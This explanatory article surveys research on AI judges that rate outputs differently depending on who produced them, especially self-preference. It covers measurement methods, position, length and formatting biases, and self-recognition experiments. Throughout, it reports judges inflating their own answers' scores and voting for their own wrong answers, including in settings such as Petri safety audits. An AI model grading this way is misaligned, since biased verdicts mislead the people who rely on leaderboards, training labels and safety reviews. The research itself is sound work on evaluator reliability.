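# When AI evaluators judge outputs by who produced them

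## What an AI evaluator does and what it means to judge by producer

An AI evaluator, or judge, is a language model that scores or compares texts, most often the answers of other language models. The practice is called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). It spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and because no simple program can mark an essay or a piece of advice. Judges now help rank models, produce training data and check new models for dangerous behaviour.

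The producer is the person or model whose output a judge reads. A judge shows producer-sensitivity when its verdict changes with the producer, or with cues about who the producer is, while the quality of the output stays the same. The best-known case is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

### From prompt to verdict

The standard formats come from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and had GPT-4 and other models grade chatbots' answers to it. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives an instruction, the user's question and two answers labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The instruction is to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers,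 their length and the assistants' names. The judge writes a short explanation and then A, B, or C for a tie. In single-answer grading, which later work calls pointwise, the judge sees one answer and rates it from 1 to 10. Either format can include a reference solution. On maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, since 6 models make 15 pairs and 60 models make 1,770. Pointwise grading scales better, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when someone changes the judge model. Many evaluators now add a rubric, a written description of what earns each score.

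A verdict can also carry a degree of confidence. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) take the probabilities that the judge assigns to writing "A" and "B", and divide the probability of "A" by the sum of the two. If "A" has probability 0.6 and "B" has 0.2, answer A scores 0.75. They swap the order of the answers, repeat the calculation and average the two results.

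On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of human experts on 85% of the votes where neither side called a tie, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. The best of them on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label 85% of the time but scored only 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

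### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards are the most visible use of AI evaluators. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of office work in which judges compare two models' submissions for depth of analysis and for presentation. The results are used to calculate Elo ratings, which rank models by which opponents they beat, as in chess. The company draws its judges from a panel of three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash), which it says reduces bias toward submissions from the judge's own model or family. Only one judge decides each comparison, so the panel dilutes favouritism across many comparisons but doesn't remove it from any one of them. The company also has a test of short videos made from code, for which Gemini 4 Argon is the only judge.

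Developers also use judges to produce preference labels for training, which record which of two answers the judge rated better. Often they first use the labels to train a reward model, which learns to give any single answer a score. A pairwise judge compares both answers directly, whereas a reward model, as *JudgeBench* (2024) notes, scores each one separately, and the answer with the higher score is preferred. Under the usual formula, a lead of d points means a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) that the labeller preferred the higher-scoring answer. If a reward model gives 2.0 to a complete cake recipe and 1.0 to one with no oven temperature, the probability that the labeller preferred the complete recipe is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. Developers then train another model, the policy, to write answers that score higher, so the policy can pick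 up quirks in the judge's labels.

Safety review is a newer use. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which an "auditor" model draws a target model into simulated situations. A judge model then rates each transcript from 0.0 to 1.0 on scales such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and concerning behaviour in general. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A lenient mark here could hide a dangerous tendency, which is worse than misranking a model on a leaderboard.

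### Judging by producer as a failed invariance

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the cleanest statement of what a judge ought to ignore. They write the judge as a function J that takes an item x and a criterion c and returns a verdict. Let T be an edit that leaves the correct verdict on x unchanged. A sound judge then satisfies

J(x, c) = J(Tx, c)

for every such T. The idea comes from tests that Ribeiro and colleagues designed for ordinary language-processing models. Among the things that move judges while carrying no information about quality, Chen and colleagues list metadata about the author.

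An evaluator is producer-sensitive when it fails this condition as the source changes. This is easy to test by showing it one essay under two names. The content is identical, so any lasting difference in score comes from the name, and nobody needs to know how good the essay is. Testing is harder with two different essays of equal quality from different producers. Their scores should match on average, but someone has to establish that the essays are equally good. That requires a gold judgment, meaning a verdict from people, trusted graders or a checkable answer. Most of the difficulty in measuring self-preference lies in getting that judgment.

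Whether an evaluator should consider who produced an output also depends on the criterion. An author's name should not affect a score for clarity, but it should affect a judgment about whether the author had a conflict of interest.

Invariance alone does not make a good judge, because a judge that gives every answer seven out of ten is perfectly invariant. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the verdict must change when an edit changes the correct verdict. They tested seven judges on both conditions, using edits that made scientific claims overreach their evidence and edits that changed only the wording. With thresholds set for at least 90% invariance, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the wording edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that made claims overreach. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) builds a test suite from the same two conditions,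 in which a new layout or a paraphrase should not change the score but a rewrite that violates the rubric should.

### Outside the text and inside it

Information about who produced an answer can come from outside the text, such as a name above the answer or a position in the conversation that marks it as the judge's own earlier reply. It can also come from the text itself, through its wording, its formatting or a watermark. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choices that someone with a secret key can detect. For instance, when the key favours "large", a model might choose it over "big" slightly more often than it otherwise would.

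Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, isolated the outside kind. He took four documents he had written, gave each six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude" and "Document_from_Sergey", and had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon mark the writing from 0 to 10, 152 times per combination. The judges saw the filename as a line in the prompt. The filenames changed the marks, but on average the judges did not consistently favour their own name. Compared with a rival's label, a judge's own label changed the average mark by −0.04 points for Sol, −0.10 for Sonnet and +0.05 for Argon. The effect varied by document. Sonnet marked a book excerpt 0.56 points lower under its own family's name than under a rival's, and an exam answer 0.75 points higher.

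His second experiment, which used 90 texts written by models, allows a comparison between the effect of the text itself and that of the label. When the texts had neutral filenames, Argon gave its own family's texts an extra 0.55 points and Sol gave an extra 0.34, while Sonnet took off 0.28. These figures are adjusted for each judge's leniency and for how each writer scored with the other judges. Labeling those same texts with the judge's own family name instead of a rival's added only 0.16 for Argon and 0.02 for Sol, and had no clear effect for Sonnet. For these judges, the text itself therefore affected scores more than the label did. Some of that effect could still reflect quality that only one judge recognizes, because the adjustment removes only quality that all the judges recognize.

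*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes another difficulty with experiments that label model-written text. The judge may react to the text's style as well as to the label, and a real model name carries a reputation. A Claude judge that gives higher scores to anything labeled "Claude" may be responding to Claude's reputation rather than favoring itself. Popov's own documents avoid the style problem but not the reputation problem.

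Formatting is a cue inside an answer that can sway a judge even if the judge doesn't recognize the producer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Two people who reviewed 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This preference would benefit any producer that habitually writes in bullet points.

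### Perplexity, position and length

Familiarity is another inside cue. It is usually measured by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a given model. A language model gives each next word a probability (strictly, it works on fragments of words, called tokens). Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives the three words of the reply "Dogs chase cats" probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, their product is 1/64 and their geometric mean is the cube root of that, 1/4. The perplexity is therefore 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely words at each step. A model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, so the same reply would be more familiar to it.

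Those numbers are close to real ones. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four families of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) compare answers from the same four families. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for text from the others, or perplexities of about 2 and 4.

Two other biases don't depend on who produced an answer but can be mistaken for producer-sensitivity. One is position bias, a preference for the answer in a particular place. If a judge favors the first answer and an experimenter always puts the judge's own answer first, the result looks like self-preference. Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias with pairs of very similar answers. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. Their remedy, still the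 common one, is to run both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of answers affects them. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first-placed answer's share of wins was from one half, and the values ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. The effect also depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored a near-perfect 0.004 on that measure, yet it shows one of the most visible position effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where judges compare original machine-learning research with versions containing a planted flaw. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of pairs changed winner when the order changed, and the figure for the Gemma judge was 78.8%. Indecision alone cannot explain Gemma's figure, because if a judge independently picks its favoured answer with probability p each time, the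 chance that two verdicts differ is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half.

Verdicts that change with the order of the answers are also less accurate. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the verdict in the original order matched the reference answer on 60–69% of the stable pairs and on 47–51% of the pairs that flipped, which is about chance. Order affects rubrics too. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that reordering the score descriptions in a rubric changed which answer came top on 15% to 41% of prompts.

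Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. If a judge tends to write long answers itself, this bias could be mistaken for self-preference. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time. Recent results seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues report almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B. Soumik reports a length bias of +0.44 for the same Llama model, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a slight preference for brevity (−0.12) for Claude Sonnet 4. The results probably differ because Soumik lengthened answers in ways that should not have changed their quality, while Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs, which differ in many ways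 at once. Soumik's controlled pairs are therefore better evidence about length bias.

### From self-enhancement to self-preference

Zheng and colleagues also examined whether judges favour their own answers, which they called "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They compared each model's win rate under model judges with its win rate under human ones. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were few, so they did not conclude whether the models had this bias. They said a controlled test was hard because one cannot easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Later researchers came to call the bias self-preference. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked it to models' ability to recognise their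 own text, and Wataoka and colleagues proposed perplexity as the cause. In one of Wataoka and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began its list by explaining that, as a language model, it could not see the user's surroundings, and GPT-3.5 simply gave a list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, while GPT-4 preferred its own.

A producer's identity could reach the score by several routes:

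- The judge may recognise a text as its own and mark it up for that reason.
- The wording may be familiar, so that the judge rewards low perplexity or a style it would have used itself, with no recognition involved.
- Judge and producer may share a developer, an ancestor model or training data, and with them the same tastes and blind spots.
- A watermark may shift the producer's word choices in a direction that the judge happens to favour or penalise.
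- Someone may simply tell the judge who wrote the text, truthfully or not.

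## Telling favouritism apart from better answers

These routes matter only if judges favour their own work, and a judge's win rate for its own answers cannot show that, because those answers may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but on average the other judges also ranked Opus's answers highest. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors, but this was still a little higher than the other judges placed it.

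In an invented example, a judge compares its own answers to 100 questions with a rival's and picks its own 70 times. That is 20 points above an even split, but the gap measures favouritism only if the two models are equally good.

### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replace the even split with a gold judgment. Here σ stands for the logistic formula that turns a lead in reward score into a probability. Let δ be the amount by which the judge's answer is better than the rival's, and b the judge's bias towards its own answer. The judge then picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), and an unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The DBG score (for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the average gap over all questions:

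DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

In practice, the DBG score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold judges' win rate for the same answers. Suppose the invented judge's answer is better in 60 of the 100 pairs. Its DBG score is then 70 − 60 = 10 points, half of the apparent bias.

Chen, Wang and colleagues used the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the gold standard, and tested judges from other families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while the Llama judge picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The gold-standard panel picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so the gap between the two judges is not evidence of self-preference by Qwen, which if anything underrated its own answers.

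The correction depends on the accuracy of the gold judgments. On 100 questions, the panel gave the larger of two Llama models a win rate of 66% and human annotators gave it 63%, but the panel and the annotators agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs. A three-point error in the gold win rate is as large as some of the biases being measured. Models also share mistakes. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human labels on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with the humans (a kappa of 0.46 against 0.28), and on 8.9% of comparisons all five contradicted the human label with the same verdict. Each label came from one annotator, so some of these disagreements may be human errors. Still, any preference that the judge shares with a gold panel of models cancels out of the DBG score.

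The size of the score also depends on how good the judge's own answers are. When the two answers are equally good, a bias of b = 0.5 raises the rate at which the judge picks its own answer by 12 percentage points. When the judge's answer is better by δ = 3, the same bias raises that rate only from 95% to 97%, because the judge would pick its own answer nearly every time even without bias.

Weak models have the opposite problem. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 points against answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the 14B version scored 2.1, and Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. But a judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time. If its answers are almost never better, its DBG score will be close to 50 points even if it has no favouritism.

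### Deserved and undeserved wins

Where answers can be checked, one can sort a judge's votes for itself into right and wrong ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, did so with competition maths (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, each pair in both orders. The two measures below use only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct:

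- The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of the judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was the correct one.
- The harmful self-preference propensity is the share of pairs with a wrong answer from the judge in which it voted for that answer anyway.

Suppose the invented judge picks its own answer in 54 of the 60 pairs where it is better and in 16 of the 40 where it is worse. Its legitimate ratio is 54/70, or 77%, and its harmful propensity is 16/40, or 40%. Its DBG score of 10 is the 16 wins it should not have given itself minus the 6 it should have but did not. A judge with 40 undeserved wins and 30 undeserved losses would be much less accurate but get the same DBG score.

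Much of the self-preference in strong models was legitimate. For the largest Qwen and Llama judges, the legitimate ratio was 95% to 97% on maths and 81% to 89% on the other two tests. Models that did better at a task also judged it more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. But the ratio is high partly because strong models' answers are often correct. A judge that always voted for itself would have a legitimate ratio of 60% in the invented case, and of 95% if its answers were correct in 95% of the pairs.

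The harmful propensity doesn't have this flaw, and it tended to rise with ability. Strong models are seldom wrong, but when they are, they often still vote for their own answer. When Qwen2.5-72B, the best performer, was wrong and the other answer was correct, it voted for its own 86% of the time on maths and 73% on MMLU. The link with ability was weaker on code.

### Wrong answers by other models

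A judge may vote for its own wrong answer without favouring itself. It has already answered the question wrongly, so it may not be able to tell which answer is right. It may guess, or it may accept the same mistake no matter who made it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for this with what they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline. For each question that the judge got wrong, they find another model that also got it wrong. They put that model's answer in place of the judge's, keep the opposing answer the same, and ask the judge again. If s is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over the opposing one, the quantity of interest is

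Δ = s(judge's own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

averaged over the questions. When several models failed the same question, their values of s are averaged first. A paired t-test then checks whether the average Δ is above zero.

The invented judge picks 14 of 40 comparable wrong answers by other models, or 35%, compared with 40% of its own wrong answers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
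|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate against an even split | 70/100 − 50/100 | 20 points |
| DBG score | 70/100 − 60/100 | 10 points |
| Harmful self-preference propensity | 16/40 | 40% of the pairs it should lose |
| Evaluator Quality Baseline | 16/40 − 14/40 | 5 points on those pairs |

A five-point difference on 40 pairs is two votes, or 2% of the original 100 comparisons. It could be luck, since the standard error of the difference is about 11 points if the two sets of votes are independent.

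Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier lines of research this way, with 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference measured on wrong or inferior answers was explained by how the judge handled such answers from anyone. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one. The correction also overturns the conclusion about model size that Chen, Wang and colleagues drew from the DBG score. On AlpacaEval, the same set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B picked its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, but it was mostly guessing, since it picked other models' inferior answers about as often (a difference of −0.2 points). The 32B version guessed less but favoured itself more, picking its own inferior answers 22.3% of the time, which was 11.9 points more often than it picked other models'.

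Some large effects survived on MMLU as well. Qwen2.5-72B's rate of 62.0% left an excess of 19.3 points, and Llama-3.3-70B's rate of 65.4% left 23.3 points, although these figures rest on only 50 and 58 questions. On news summaries the effect reversed, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picking their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior ones. Those summaries come from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's self-recognition experiments, so the reversal weakens one of the field's founding results.

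The quality of the baseline depends on how comparable the substitute answers are to the judge's own. One wrong answer can be much more plausible than another. On open-ended tasks the match is even looser, because we know only that the gold judges preferred the opposing answer to both. Roytburg and colleagues found that the substitutes' overall win rates tracked the judges' own closely (a correlation of 0.85). They also repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the *same* wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent but noisier results. The second check matters more because it addresses the possibility that a judge favours a conclusion rather than its own text. The baseline can also overcorrect, because if some substitutes come from models related to the judge and the judge favours those too, subtracting the baseline removes real favouritism from the result.

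For tasks with no right answer, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, look for pairs of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 answers from 20 other models on a scale from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equals. The bias is the rate at which a judge picks its own answer in both orders, minus the rate at which it picks a designated answer in both orders when neither is its own:

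β = ρ(own) − ρ(others)

Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were near zero. The values ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The subtraction corrects for judges that change their verdict with the order, but a judge that favours the style it writes in will still get a positive β. The matching is also rough, since the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, twice the margin within which answers count as equal. When three experts grouped cases chosen to be difficult by quality, their grouping matched the automatic one on 79.8% of pairs.

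### One answer, several judges

Ansari and colleagues avoid having to match different answers by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. For model j, Answer Rank Bias is

ARB = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from judge j)

Rank 1 is best, so if the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the Answer Rank Bias is +3. An answer's quality alone doesn't raise this score, because the other judges rank the same answer.

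All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 places. The win rate it gave itself implies that it ranked its own answers 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. GPT-5.6 Terra followed at 2.22 places and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 1.24. The remaining five were between 0.32 and 0.97.

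Two features of ranks distort these figures. First, a model whose answers already rank near the top can't lift them much further. The other judges ranked Opus's answers about 2.0 on average, so the most it could have scored was about +1.0, and it scored +0.97. Its bias may be larger than that. Second, when a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes other answers down, which inflates the measured bias of the judges that wrote them. If each of eight judges lifts its own answer by s places, the others drop by s/7 on average, and the measured bias is s + s/7. By this arithmetic, about 1.07 of the 1.22 places come from judges lifting their own answers.

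The bias persisted when the conditions changed. In the original test, judges scored the answers on five criteria (accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness) before ranking them. When judges ranked answers to 100 questions without those criteria, the bias was +1.26. In 200 simulated consultations, in which the eight models played the doctor and then ranked one another's conversations, it was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62, and did not clearly change as the conversations grew longer.

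On 200 of the original questions, Ansari and colleagues also showed the judges which model had written each answer. The bias fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15, even though the names should have made it easier for judges to promote themselves if they were trying to. Only Opus's drop was individually significant after correction for multiple tests. Hiding names, the most obvious safeguard, would therefore not have reduced the bias here, and its cause must lie mostly in the text.

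Answer Rank Bias cannot show whether a judge or the other seven judges are right about its answer. The other seven are also models, and they may miss a real merit that the judge detects. The team had not completed its blinded review by physicians, so nobody knows how often Sol was right to rank its own medical advice highly.

Comparing scores instead of ranks adds another complication, because judges differ in strictness. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it still ranked them above 93.7% of the competition because it was even stricter with other models' answers.

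Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, deal with this by standardising the scores. Four judges rated dialogues in which AI agents handled simulated customers' complaints. For dialogue i and judge j, the preference advantage is

d(i, j) = (s(i, j) − μ(j))/σ(j) − the average of the same quantity for the other three judges

where s(i, j) is the score, and μ(j) and σ(j) are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores judge j gave. A strict judge and a lenient one then use the same scale. Every judge's largest advantage went to its own family's agent: 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. All four figures are statistically significant, but they did not affect the top of the ranking. Each judge still put GPT-5's agent first and DeepSeek's second.

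### The matrix model

When every model both writes and judges, the scores form a square table with producers as rows and judges as columns. The cells on the diagonal are the ones in which a model judges itself. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, breaks such a table down with a standard statistical model:

score(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ·[i = j] + e(i, j)

- μ is a constant that sets the overall level of the scores.
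- a(i) is the producer effect. It absorbs whatever makes producer i's text attractive to all the judges, whether that is real quality or a style they all like.
- b(j) is the judge effect, which absorbs how lenient or strict judge j is with everyone.
- γ is the own-model premium. The bracket equals 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so γ picks up only what a judge adds for its own text.
- e(i, j) is what is left over, including any particular liking that one model has for another's text.

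The table helps because a judge that favours its own text can still score both texts equally. Suppose model A's text is worth 7 and model B's is worth 6, and each judge adds one point to its own text. A then gives its own text 8 and B's text 6, while B gives both texts 7. B's equal scores hide the same bias as A's. In a complete table, the estimate of γ is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells, here 7.5 − 6.5 = 1.

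Two models are not enough to be sure, though. The same four numbers would appear if the texts were equally good, B were fair but one point more lenient than A, and A added two points to its own text. The premium of 1 would then be the average of A's 2 and B's 0. With more judges, we can see how a model that wrote neither text rates both.

To test whether γ could be due to chance, Żatuchin shuffles which judge counts as "self" for each producer. Five models allow 120 arrangements, and the p-value is the share of them with a premium at least as large as the one observed. Collecting more verdicts has limited benefit because each pairing of judge and producer has quirks that do not average out. In a study of judges choosing between two texts, five models with 200 verdicts per cell would detect a true premium of five percentage points 66% of the time. Raising the number of verdicts to 3,000 per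 cell would increase this to 85%, while using eight models with 200 verdicts per cell would increase it to 86%. Żatuchin detected no premium in three published tables, all of older models.

The model assumes one γ for all judges, which describes them poorly if some favour themselves and others do the reverse. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports an experiment in which ten judges scored their own and one another's selections, and fits the data first with a single self-effect and then with one that varies by judge. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 scored themselves highly, but so did the other judges, so part of the raw gap between self-scores and other scores reflected quality. When the self-effect could vary, its average was no longer significant on any scoring dimension, but judges differed substantially, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63.

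### What survives in current models

One judge can be checked without fitting the whole table. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real requests from scientists, takes the gap between a judge's score for its own work and its scores for other models' work, then subtracts the same gap in the other judges' scores. Taking the gap removes the effect of the judge's overall strictness, and the subtraction removes the effect of the quality of its work. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges and markedly less strict with itself. It also had the largest bias in the medical study, which used a different task and measure, so it is the best-supported case of self-preference among recent judges.

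In other tests the effect can be tiny. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, also used three judges and compared each one's score for a response with the average of the other two. Only the Google judge showed a clear preference for its own maker's models. When a judge scored responses from its own exact model, the effect moved the final three-judge average by only about 0.01.

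The task probably explains part of this difference. Using human labels as the reference, Mikhailov and colleagues found self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points in nine of twelve pairings where a model judged its own answers or those of a related model. Self-preference averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but only 1.7 for safety, where the annotators called most pairs a tie. A judge's own taste can affect the verdict more when the criterion is subjective. Judges do not always favour their own answers, though. In the same data, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own by 10.0 points, while Llama-3.3-70B marked its own down by 3.2. Żatuchin also cites a study by Guey and Bougault that used a program to check whether answers followed instructions. It found no self-preference in four mid-tier model families, although it could have missed effects below 13 points.

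A judge's capability does not predict its bias well after controlling for answer quality. In the reanalysis by Roytburg and colleagues, more of the bias remained in larger models, but those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Among the eight recent judges that Ansari and colleagues tested, the ranking by bias did not match the ranking by quality. Opus wrote the best answers but ranked fourth in bias, while Sol ranked fourth in quality and first in bias. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers, and both showed below-average bias. Yang and colleagues likewise found judges that could easily tell a good answer from a bad one but still favoured their own when the answers were equally good. A high benchmark score is therefore no evidence that a judge will be fair to competitors.

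Reasoning before judging can reduce a judge's votes for its own wrong answers without reducing its favouritism. Chen, Wei and colleagues had judges answer at once, reason step by step, or use long chains of reasoning, the last with versions of the models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The harmful propensity fell with each increase in reasoning on maths and MMLU. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to step-by-step judging, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen judges seemed to favour themselves *more*. These findings are compatible because reasoning helps a judge notice that an answer is wrong, whoever wrote it. The judge then votes less often for its own wrong answers and for other models' wrong answers, but the difference between the two does not necessarily shrink.

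Comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones support the same conclusion. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested three models built on the same Qwen2.5-32B base. The DBG score was 2.6 points for the ordinary version, 4.8 for the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and 0.6 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. QwQ's score is low partly because the gold panel already gave its answers 92.4% of the wins, which left little room to overrate them. In Yang and colleagues' data, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B favoured itself slightly more than the ordinary one did (+0.12 against +0.09), while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored about −0.10. Those two negative scores may be unreliable, because each judge rarely picked the same answer again when the order was swapped, even when neither answer was its own.

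## Whether judges recognise their own text

One explanation for self-preference is that a judge identifies its own writing and favours it for that reason. To do this, the judge must be able to tell its own text from text by others, an ability called self-recognition, and must use that ability when it grades. A judge that passes every authorship test could still ignore authorship when grading.

### Training judges to recognise themselves

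Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models recognise and prefer their own news summaries. They used 1,000 articles each from XSUM, where the summary is a single sentence, and CNN/DailyMail, where it is a few short highlights. Each article came with a human summary, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each wrote another. In the pairwise test, a model received two summaries and answered separate prompts about which one it had written and which was better. In the individual test, it received one summary and either answered yes or no to having written it or rated it from 1 to 5.

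GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models. Most of this ability disappeared when the models saw only one summary at a time. Llama 2 gave a probability of 0.71 to 0.73 that it was the author, whoever had written the summary. GPT-4's average probability stayed below 0.2 for every source, including itself.

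In their main experiment, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a narrow task) to pick their own summary from a pair. After training on 500 articles, both models were right more than 90% of the time. Their self-preference also rose, and across the trained models it increased roughly linearly with self-recognition. This held even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

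To test whether any training would have this effect, the team also trained models on unrelated tasks: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. These models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and self-preference, so the unrelated tasks did not raise self-preference independently of recognition. The higher marks that trained models gave their own summaries do not seem to reflect better writing either, since judges slightly preferred the summaries that the models wrote before training.

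The experiment shows that teaching a judge to pick out its own text can make it prefer that text, but not that untrained judges favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues called their results evidence for the causal claim, not proof. They also claimed only that models that are generally better at recognising their own text favour it more, which leaves open whether a model prefers a particular summary because it recognised that summary.

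At least two other explanations could account for the straight-line relation between recognition and preference. First, a model that answers by position scores 0.5 on both, so if training makes it attend to the texts instead, both scores can move away from 0.5 together without one causing the other. Position did affect the answers: GPT-3.5 reversed 58% of its preferences when the order of the summaries changed, and Llama 2 reversed 89%. Second, a model that has been rewarded for picking its own summary may keep picking it when the question changes to quality. The control tasks can't rule this out, because they rewarded the model for picking other things.

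The figures for individual pairs should also be read with caution. Before any fine-tuning, the more confident a model was that it had written a summary, the more it tended to prefer that summary. The rank correlation was about 0.4 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.5 and 0.7 for Llama 2. But Llama 2 was the worst of the three models at recognising its own text, so something other than correct recognition must explain much of its correlation. The experiment also had no gold judgment of the summaries' quality, and the self-preference of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed in Roytburg and colleagues' reanalysis.

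### Claiming the best answer

A model may also claim a text as its own because it thinks the text is good, which reverses the proposed cause and effect. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in a test modelled on banks' security questions. Ten models each wrote questions meant to draw out answers that would reveal which model had given them. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

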